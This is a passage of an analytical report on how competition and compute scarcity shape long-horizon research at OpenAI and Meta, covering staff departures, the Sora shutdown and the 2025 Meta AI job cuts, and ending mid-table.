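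Competition also makes better methods more valuable by increasing how much developers spend on compute. Anthropic's compute expense in the third quarter of 2026 was about $40 billion at an annual rate. Halving it would save $20 billion a year, so the same search would break even with a 1% chance of success, or 4% if rivals copied the method after three months. Competition for chips can therefore offset much of the value lost to imitation, at least for methods that reduce all compute spending.

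### When pressure favoured a new method

A company in a hurry may use new methods instead of training a larger model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the new techniques behind reasoning models, which improved post-training, the stage after pretraining.

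In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With new post-training techniques, the same $2 million could bring a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain to similar performance. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more months and more chips for experiments. OpenAI probably chose a smaller model to finish sooner, since Anthropic's models were already beating its own at coding.

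*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) tabulates scores from Kaplan's post that suggest how much the new method helped. The loss comes from OpenAI's own test, and the capability score comes from an index that Anthropic maintains.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5, a much larger model | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1, a reasoning model | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
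| o3, a later reasoning model | About 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o through better pretraining, while o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o without any improvement in loss. The comparison somewhat overstates o1's advantage, because a reasoning model uses more compute on each answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference.

Time pressure thus favoured whichever approach would be ready first. By 2025 that was a new method, which OpenAI had already shown to work with o1 the year before, so extending it was short-term research. The GPT-5 decision is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would have treated the same idea before anyone knew whether it would work.

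### How fast methods have improved

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute. To measure it across many kinds of model, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to compare models that had taken different tests. They assumed that each model has one level of capability, *C*ₘ, and each test one level of difficulty, *D*_b:

score = σ(*α*_b · (*C*ₘ − *D*_b))

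The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and *α*_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI's summary of the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million one year would cost about $17 million the next. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1 times a year. By these figures, better methods account for somewhat more than half of the yearly gain in capability, though the two estimates come from different sets of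 models.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $220 million, or roughly 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both statements can be true if much of a developer's compute goes into finding and testing methods before a relatively cheap final run.

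Followers may improve even faster than leaders. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient beside them. But if even the lower figure is right, a company cannot expect to keep an efficiency advantage for long.

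### OpenAI's record of its own loss

Capability test results reflect both pretraining and everything done to a model afterward. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures for pretraining alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well OpenAI's base models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code, which they had not seen in training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where the company stood.

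The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next fragment of text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct fragment.

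In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute would make the loss fall more slowly each year. The faster fall means that OpenAI used much more compute than before, found better methods, or did both.

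LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then used chips it had previously been unable to use well. On this account, the gains came from two years of mundane research by people, not a sudden breakthrough.

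The bend may also exaggerate the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's sample was small and that the company changed how it divides text into fragments when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The sample is also all code, so a company that trained on more code could improve its score without improving as much elsewhere. Raschka expects some of the gains to come from "fairly boring work" of this kind, such as deciding how much code to include.

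Pretraining accounts for only part of the progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. Broad capability indices also did not show the change in trend that loss did in 2026. METR researchers suggested that models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A sevenfold change in the loss trend is therefore poor evidence that research became seven times as productive.

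### Big ideas or small improvements

None of these totals separates speculative research from routine tuning. Gundlach and colleagues tried something similar for the years before 2023 by removing improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together delivered only 7.9-fold.

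Two changes account for most of the estimated 3,360-fold gain in efficiency at large scale by 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and correcting the balance between data and model size contributed another 3.7. All the other changes included in the estimate contributed a combined factor of only about 2.6. These large-scale figures are extrapolated from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

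Not all big gains came from speculative research. The Transformer was a new design, but the corrected balance came from careful and expensive measurement of existing models. The same finding complicates the yearly estimates of algorithmic progress. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, a company that adds chips without inventing anything will appear to have improved its methods. Some recent progress may therefore be due to the Transformer, which dates from 2017, and to the capital spending that let developers exploit it.

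Byrnes, who says he is no expert in training language models, thinks that changes to the core learning method have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training data. He gives much of the remaining credit to better data and to engineering for particular chips. For example, nanochat, a small model, matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from learning methods and 2.5 from engineering. In a reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critic lists many published improvements that Byrnes left out, including a training algorithm called Muon, which the critic considers worth a factor of two alone.

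The two disagree about the total, but both describe a long series of modest improvements between rare large ones. The latest large improvement was reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and reasoning models appeared at roughly that time. A company that funded only modest improvements would have kept up in most years and fallen behind when reasoning models appeared, but it could then have copied the new method, as several companies did.

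### Paying for AI that does AI research

Competition already drives spending on building AI that can do AI research, a project that might take years and might fail. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said the company might fail to do so. Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

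Anthropic calls its version of the goal "closing the loop", which would end with Claude designing and training its own successor. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. Companies tend to present every risk at its worst in a prospectus, for legal reasons, but Anthropic was still citing competition to shareholders as the reason to fund research with no known completion date.

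Automating AI research is uncertain and may be slow, but it is close to a product at every stage. A model that can do a tenth of a researcher's job is already worth selling to programmers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a test that asks Claude to speed up the training of a small model, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Because automated research earns revenue along the way, its funding is weak evidence that competing companies would also pay for research that earns nothing for five years.

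How much AI has sped up research is disputed. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI had doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's had doubled only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have learned to use the same method at large scale a year later.

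If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up came more from an ordinary discovery than from automation. A rival would also have needed about a year to get the full benefit of OpenAI's method, even though several companies had released reasoning models within months. For discoveries this hard to exploit, the 4% break-even figure would be more accurate than the 16% figure.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives another reason for scepticism by comparing forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts implied that AI could handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed, and 41 times as long as Google's. Research problems are messier than test questions, and researchers also have to decide what the question should be.

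### Longer or shorter horizons

Automation could make long projects attractive by shortening them. In the earlier example, a developer chooses between a chatbot improvement that pays 100 in one year and a new learning method that pays 300 in five years, with a discount rate of 10% and a 30% yearly risk that a rival overtakes either project. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research, and the yearly risk rises to 60% because rivals also work twice as fast.

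| Who works twice as fast | Value today of the chatbot improvement | Value today of the new learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67 | 41 |
| This company alone | 82 | 110 |
| Every company | 70 | 52 |
| Every company, but only on routine work | 70 | 9 |

If only one company had fast automated researchers, it would switch to the long project. When every company has them, each project takes half as long but has twice the risk per year, so a company's only gain is the interest it saves by finishing sooner. The last row is the worst for long-horizon research, because the long project still takes five years while rivals' routine improvements arrive faster. If those improvements did not put the long project at risk, it would still be worth 41.

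The last row most closely resembles the present. Anthropic writes that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals. In one project, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week closing about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Many long-horizon problems, including continual learning, have no agreed score for agents to optimize.

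Claude's judgement may be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had made a wrong turn and asked models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly, these percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than they do overall. If the improvement extends to choosing whole projects, the third row becomes more realistic than the fourth.

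Companies that expect research to be automated can also delay long projects. Suppose a project would take five years from the start of 2026, but automated researchers arrive at the start of 2028 and work five times as fast. A company that waited for them would finish at the start of 2029. One that started in 2026 would finish only about five months earlier, after paying for two extra years of work. Waiting looks sensible on those assumptions, but if automation arrives late, the company that waited has neither the method nor the people who could have developed it.

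Cheaper research, by contrast, would let companies afford many more long shots. If agents cut the cost of the $200 million search to $20 million, it would break even at a 1.6% chance of success, even if rivals imitated the result after three months. But agents reduce spending on salaries more readily than spending on chips. Anthropic notes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute. Faster coding also does not make data centres open sooner. Until agents get better at choosing problems, automation seems more likely to shorten the horizon of most projects than to lengthen it, because a company with thousands of automated researchers will have far more ideas than chips to test them on, and the easiest experiments to approve will be those that can show a better score within days.

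## How OpenAI divides computing power between ChatGPT and exploratory research

OpenAI doesn't have enough chips to test all its ideas. Its researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project, according to a February 2026 *Financial Times* article that The Irish Times republished as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. The article draws on accounts from 10 current and former employees, most of them unnamed.

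OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the priorities. Every one to two months they rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, as Chen explained in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). OpenAI then had about 500 research staff. Chen said allocating compute was itself a way to tell them what mattered most, and that people were "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for chips. He said the hardest decision was telling a team that OpenAI could not fund its project for now.

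Pachocki described OpenAI's criteria for dividing compute in an April 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. OpenAI reserves a large part of its compute for the methods it expects to scale best, even when the same chips could speed up many smaller projects. For any method, he and Chen ask whether they understand it, whether it will scale and whether later work can build on it. A team with a new method often can't answer these questions with a fitted curve, as a team improving an established method can.

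By June, OpenAI had become more directive. Chen said in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that the company was tying three to five bets into its main plan from each of its research organisations, which cover pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training. Managers also get flexible pools of compute to use on whatever they believe in. An unusual idea may depend on those pools, because a manager can support it without first persuading Chen and Pachocki. OpenAI has not published the size of the pools.

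### How a project can end without a formal cut

In the months before February 2026, OpenAI often refused requests for computing power from researchers who did not work on language models, people close to the company told the *Financial Times*. Others received too little to validate their ideas.

Too little compute can do as much damage as none. Two training runs of the same design give slightly different scores by chance, so a team has to repeat its experiment to know whether a new method helped. For an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs roughly this many runs of each design:

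*n* = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (*σ* / *δ*)²

Here *σ* is the typical variation between runs and *δ* is the improvement. If the two are equal, the team needs 16 runs of the new method and 16 of the old. With a quarter of that compute, it can run each method only four times, and its chance of detecting the improvement falls to about 29%, so a method that works would usually go into the next ranking with results that fail to show it.

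Frequent ranking is another risk for long projects. At OpenAI's pace, a five-year project would go through 30 to 60 reviews. If it had a 98% chance of surviving each one, independently of the others, it would have a 30% to 55% chance of surviving them all. Real reviews are not independent, since executives will probably keep supporting a project they like, but a long project still has many more chances to lose its compute than one that ends in three months.

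A company can end a research project without announcing it by denying the team chips. The team then produces no results, its members join better-supported projects, and the company's total spending on research stays the same. Outsiders may learn of it only when someone resigns. OpenAI's earlier Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, had also struggled to get compute.

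### The code red

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google's new Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's model on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was quickly getting better at writing code. Google had declared a code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025).

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and asked staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personalised. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) quotes him calling it "a critical time for ChatGPT". Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) recalled that only a year before, ChatGPT had been growing so fast that OpenAI complained of having too little compute to serve its users.

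Most of the delayed projects named in the press were products, so the memo is weak evidence that OpenAI cut exploratory research. The memo could still have affected that research indirectly, because giving 800 million users faster answers can require chips and engineers that researchers would otherwise have had.

Core Memory released its interview with Chen on the day of the memo. In the interview, recorded a few days after Gemini 3 came out, he warned against getting caught up in competition. He said a company could always ship a small update and lead for a few weeks, but finding the next paradigm would matter much more. Altman was directing the company's products and Chen its research, so their positions would have been compatible if OpenAI had enough compute for both, but it did not.

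Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that, besides the refused requests, the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. A former senior employee said the company was willing in theory to do other research, but that anyone working outside its main priorities felt like "a second-class citizen".

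The article gives no figures for how much compute anyone lost, and people who have lost an argument over resources are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, several sources described the same pattern. That pattern separates language models from everything else, which is different from separating long-horizon research from short-term research. DALL-E, for example, was not a language model project but already had users, while a new way to train a language model might take years.

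### Why Tworek, Vallone and Cunningham left

The *Financial Times* linked three departures to the change in strategy, but only Jerry Tworek's directly concerned exploratory research.

Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the reasoning work that produced o1, left OpenAI in early January 2026 after nearly seven years. He told colleagues he wanted to explore research that was "hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He wanted to work on continual learning, but people close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki.

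*OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, in The Decoder, summarises an interview in which Tworek, after leaving OpenAI, gave several reasons why AI companies avoid risky research. Companies have to look strong constantly to keep their users and justify what they spend on chips. Their teams have fixed responsibilities, which makes it hard to pursue ideas that span several teams. Researchers are also paid so well that they don't want to risk their jobs on risky projects. Competition for staff drives up that pay, so it can discourage exploration even at a company with plenty of chips.

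Some of his comments fit less well with the idea that competition had made OpenAI too short-sighted. He thought Google had caught up because OpenAI made mistakes and moved too slowly. He also admired Anthropic, which had less compute and a smaller team, for its focus and its achievements in coding, where results reach customers quickly.

Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic in January. Two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. Her complaint, as they described it, was about the safety of a product already in use.

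The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025, well before the code red. In a farewell message quoted by TechBriefly (2026), he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. He worried about the independence of OpenAI's economic research, which could have been at risk however long a study took.

Other senior staff had left by August 2026, including the heads of ethics and safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Greg Brockman presented the leadership changes at the time as a shift in the company's focus. These changes are weak evidence about OpenAI's exploratory research.

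### What OpenAI answered

Chen rejected the *Financial Times* account, saying that long-term, foundational research remained central to OpenAI and "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He said hundreds of projects started by researchers were exploring long-horizon questions "beyond any single product". He added that using research in products improved the science by bringing faster feedback and more rigour. OpenAI, he said, had never been more confident in its long-term plan to build an automated researcher.

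He probably meant the majority of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, so if he had meant a majority of all compute, almost nothing would have been left for preparing the next models.

Even then, whether the claim is true depends on what counts as long-term research. The figures below are invented and show a company whose research compute triples in a year.

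| Use of research compute | First year | Second year | Long-term in a broad sense? | Long-term in a narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10 | 30 | No | No |
| Preparing the next release | 30 | 90 | No | No |
| New ways to scale language models, leading to an automated researcher | 40 | 165 | Yes | No |
| Methods outside the language-model programme | 20 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
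| Total | 100 | 300 | | |

Long-term research in the broad sense gets 60% of the compute in both years, and the amount it gets triples. In the narrow sense, its share falls from 20% to 5%, leaving researchers with a quarter fewer chips. Chen could describe the first trend and a colleague the second, and both would be telling the truth.

The broad sense has some merit, since work towards an automated researcher may need ideas nobody has had yet. But that work also earns money along the way, so OpenAI could fund it generously even if it were unwilling to wait long for a return.

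Chen's count of "hundreds" of projects is also weak evidence of how OpenAI divides its compute. If 15 main bets took 80% of the chips and 285 other projects shared the rest equally, each of the 285 would get 0.07% of the total, about a seventy-fifth of an average main bet's share. That might be plenty for a theoretical idea but far too little for a new kind of network.

### The disagreement over continual learning

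People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. If so, Tworek lost the dispute at least partly on the merits of his proposal, which also happens to researchers at companies without rivals.

Pachocki said in April that continual learning was what OpenAI was building, and that he was "a little confused" by the idea that the field had neglected it. He was referring to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from the instructions and examples it is shown, without changing its parameters. Language models have been able to do this since GPT-3. He expected reinforcement learning and greater scale to improve this ability, but thought more ideas were needed too.

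Tworek defined continual learning differently from Pachocki. He argued that people have no separate mode for learning, and that models will stay limited until they too learn directly from new data as they work. He was also interested in replacing the Transformer. OpenAI's main programme is continual learning research by Pachocki's definition, but scaling it could postpone the work Tworek thought necessary.

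OpenAI had backed an unpopular idea before. Chen recalled that when it began to invest seriously in reasoning, people inside the company asked why they should do something new "when you have a machine that works". He credited Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, with the conviction to push ahead. The episode shows that OpenAI could make a long-term bet, and that doing so depended heavily on senior support. Tworek had helped make that bet succeed, but this time Pachocki disagreed with him.

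But scientific disagreement does not fully explain a refusal. A company can sensibly pay for an approach that its chief scientist expects to fail, as in the earlier example of a $200 million search that broke even at a 4% chance of success. Either Pachocki thought the odds were even worse, or OpenAI had better uses for its chips and people. If it had better uses for them, competition mattered, because the race with Google and Anthropic was a major reason chips were scarce.

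Both research leaders have also given reasons unrelated to ChatGPT for favouring quick results. Pachocki said a research organisation would normally avoid concentrating on a model's immediate quality, but that this was changing because better models would soon speed up research. Chen said in June that there were probably few big new bets left to make before models could produce more of the innovations on their own. If they are right, OpenAI loses little by postponing a five-year project. Otherwise, someone else may do the work instead, since Tworek now has his own venture.

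### Whether users matter more than the best model

Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, thought OpenAI's advantage lay in the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT, and that people who worried about whether it had the best model were asking the wrong question. "The moat has shifted from research to user behaviour," she told the *Financial Times*, meaning that users' habits now protected OpenAI from rivals better than technical superiority did.

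On this view, moving compute to ChatGPT is a sound investment even if some research suffers. But loyal users could also make long-horizon research less risky, because a company that can keep its customers through a year with a second-best model is less likely to be overtaken before a five-year project produces results. Xiao's argument therefore explains why OpenAI might choose to favour ChatGPT, but doesn't show that it had to.

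Later events did little to support her argument. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026, and insiders blamed a disappointing model. Its managers had also spent much of the year pursuing business customers, many of whom deliberately avoid committing to one model. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September, discussed whether having a billion users might be a disadvantage.

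### What happened to Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, the product of its neglected video team. The Sora app had reached the top of the iPhone's App Store after its launch the previous September. Sora was using a lot of compute when every frontier developer was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products that were expensive to run. According to Information Age, the decision reportedly also cost OpenAI a $1 billion investment from Disney. Its managers must therefore have valued the freed chips and staff highly.

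OpenAI also dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT and stopped trying to handle purchases for shoppers. The week before, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users (Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026)). The company also dropped a planned social network, as Altman and Brockman discussed in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*.

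These cuts fit the employees' description of a company concentrating its resources, but most were to consumer products. The Sora researchers stayed at OpenAI and moved to work further from becoming a product. A spokesperson told Engadget that they would continue to work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports that staff heard the company wanted to concentrate on robotics and "other longer plays".

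Closing a product can therefore free a research team to work on longer-term problems, because it no longer has an app to maintain or users' immediate demands to meet. But the team also loses the revenue and public attention that helped justify its compute, and it has to compete in the rankings with language-model projects that have both. OpenAI has not said how many chips the team kept. Whether the team is still working on robots in 2028 will be better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to the research than what the company promised when it closed the app.

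In December 2025, Altman told staff to delay work on autonomous agents in order to prioritise ChatGPT, but by March coding agents were central to the company's plans. Pachocki said that research on what would come after the chatbot had continued and had become increasingly separate from short-term product strategy. If that separation was as strong as he described, it would have protected researchers from a change of priorities that lasted less than four months.

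### The mathematical results

OpenAI's record in mathematics in 2026 is strong evidence that it was still doing ambitious research. In May, one of its internal models disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The answer came from "a straightforward query to a chatbot", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model was a general reasoning system that had not been built specifically to prove theorems (Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture*).

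In September, an internal OpenAI model more capable than GPT-6 Astra proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began the effort only a week before announcing the proof, and the announcement raised questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians.

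In papers dated 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its model constructed a space that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. OpenAI gave two proofs, one of which has been checked in the proof language Lean (Morrison, 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*).

No planned product needed any of these theorems. They also support Pachocki's scientific judgement, because they came from the kind of language model that he had wanted to keep improving. A critic who had said in January that the existing architecture was nearly exhausted would have been wrong. (Tworek's claim was more modest. He thought that scaling still worked but that other paths deserved attention.)

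The results are harder to interpret as evidence of how far ahead OpenAI's research looks. OpenAI had started investing in reasoning years earlier, but the final step for Navier–Stokes took days. Pachocki called mathematics a "north star" for developing reasoning models because its problems can be extremely hard while their answers remain easy to score. Mathematics was therefore part of the main programme and never had to compete for compute as a separate project. It is also good publicity. Scientific American reported that OpenAI timed its proof of another old problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, to the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

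Nobody knows what Tworek's project would have found, so the theorems don't settle whether OpenAI should have given him his chips. They do show that a company can neglect some kinds of exploration and still make discoveries far from any product, if its main method is general enough. OpenAI also had help from people outside the competition among AI developers. One of its two routes to the four-dimensional result used lasagna modules, mathematical tools that Morrison had developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich and published for anyone to use.

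## Research job cuts at Meta during rising AI investment

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has an older business to pay for its chips. Its advertising brought in more than $40 billion a quarter in mid-2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). Meta still cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit that October, many of them in fundamental research.

### FAIR before and after ChatGPT

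In 2013 Mark Zuckerberg asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to start an AI laboratory at Facebook, as Meta was then called. LeCun told Heikkilä, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, that Zuckerberg agreed to let him keep his job at New York University, stay out of California and publish the laboratory's results, the three conditions LeCun had set. The laboratory, now called Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), was meant to do basic research. LeCun remembered thinking that money was "clearly not going to be a problem". He had previously seen a similar laboratory, at Bell Labs, lose its funding after a corporate reorganisation.

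After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Meta's leaders concentrated on a family of language models called Llama. FAIR built the first Llama, released in February 2023. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter, a separate product organisation called GenAI built all the later ones.

Llama 4 was widely seen as a disappointment when it came out in April 2025. An experimental version briefly ranked second on a public leaderboard where people compare anonymous answers, but Meta had customised that version for chat and released a different one to the public. *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025) reported that the public versions ranked in the 80s and 90s by October. LeCun later admitted that the published test results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different tests. He said Zuckerberg "basically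 lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

Meta reorganised twice in the next three months. In May it split its AI work into a product team and a team for Llama and related technology, and left FAIR separate (Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025)). In June it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg then put the product, Llama and FAIR teams under Wang in a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and added a new group, TBD Lab, to build the next generation of models. Meta staffed TBD Lab partly with researchers from OpenAI and Google, and reportedly offered some recruits $100 million for one year.

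FAIR lost some of its independence. Its leader, Joelle Pineau, had left earlier in 2025. LeCun now reported to Wang instead of the chief product officer, according to Fortune (2025). In August, Wang said he wanted to use many of FAIR's ideas in TBD Lab's large training runs (The Verge).

On 22 October 2025, Wang told staff that Meta was cutting roughly 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs. The cuts removed about a sixth of the unit and left just under 3,000 people. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported that they affected FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. Most of the losses were in FAIR, according to a *New York Times* report cited in SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*.

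### How much the cut could have saved

Meta did not publish the cost of the 600 employees whose jobs it cut. The table estimates the savings under three assumptions about pay, shares and benefits, and compares those estimates with the $72 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2025 (Nusca, 2025, *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*).

| Assumed yearly cost per employee | Payroll saved per year | Share of $72 billion | Equivalent days of investment |
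|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $180 million | 0.25% | 0.9 |
| $500,000 | $300 million | 0.42% | 1.5 |
| $1 million | $600 million | 0.83% | 3.0 |

If each of the 600 workers cost Meta $500,000 a year, laying them off would have saved $300 million a year, enough to cover a day and a half of Meta's investment or three recruits at $100 million each. SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) put the saving at only "several million", which is surely too low, since it would mean about $10,000 per worker.

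The first year's saving was smaller than the table shows. Meta gave departing staff 16 weeks of severance pay plus two weeks for each year of service, so someone who had been there five years received half a year's salary. Wang also encouraged people to apply for other jobs at Meta and expected most of them to find one, which would keep them on the payroll.

The saving looks somewhat larger in Meta's accounts, which spread the cost of chips, but not salaries, over several years. If Meta spread the $72 billion over six years, the charge would be $12 billion a year, and the $300 million saving would equal 2.5% of that. This might matter to a manager with a fixed staff budget, but it is still too little to explain why a company with Meta's income would cut much of its research staff.

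### Five explanations and what they predict

A company might cut research staff to make decisions faster, move money from salaries to compute, end a programme that was not working, reassure investors, or retreat from long-horizon research. Each motive should have different effects on whom the company hires, who gets compute, what researchers publish and which teams the company keeps.

| Explanation | Hiring | Compute | Publications | Teams spared |
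|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | Continues, but into small teams | Little change for surviving projects | Fewer approvals needed | Those that are already small |
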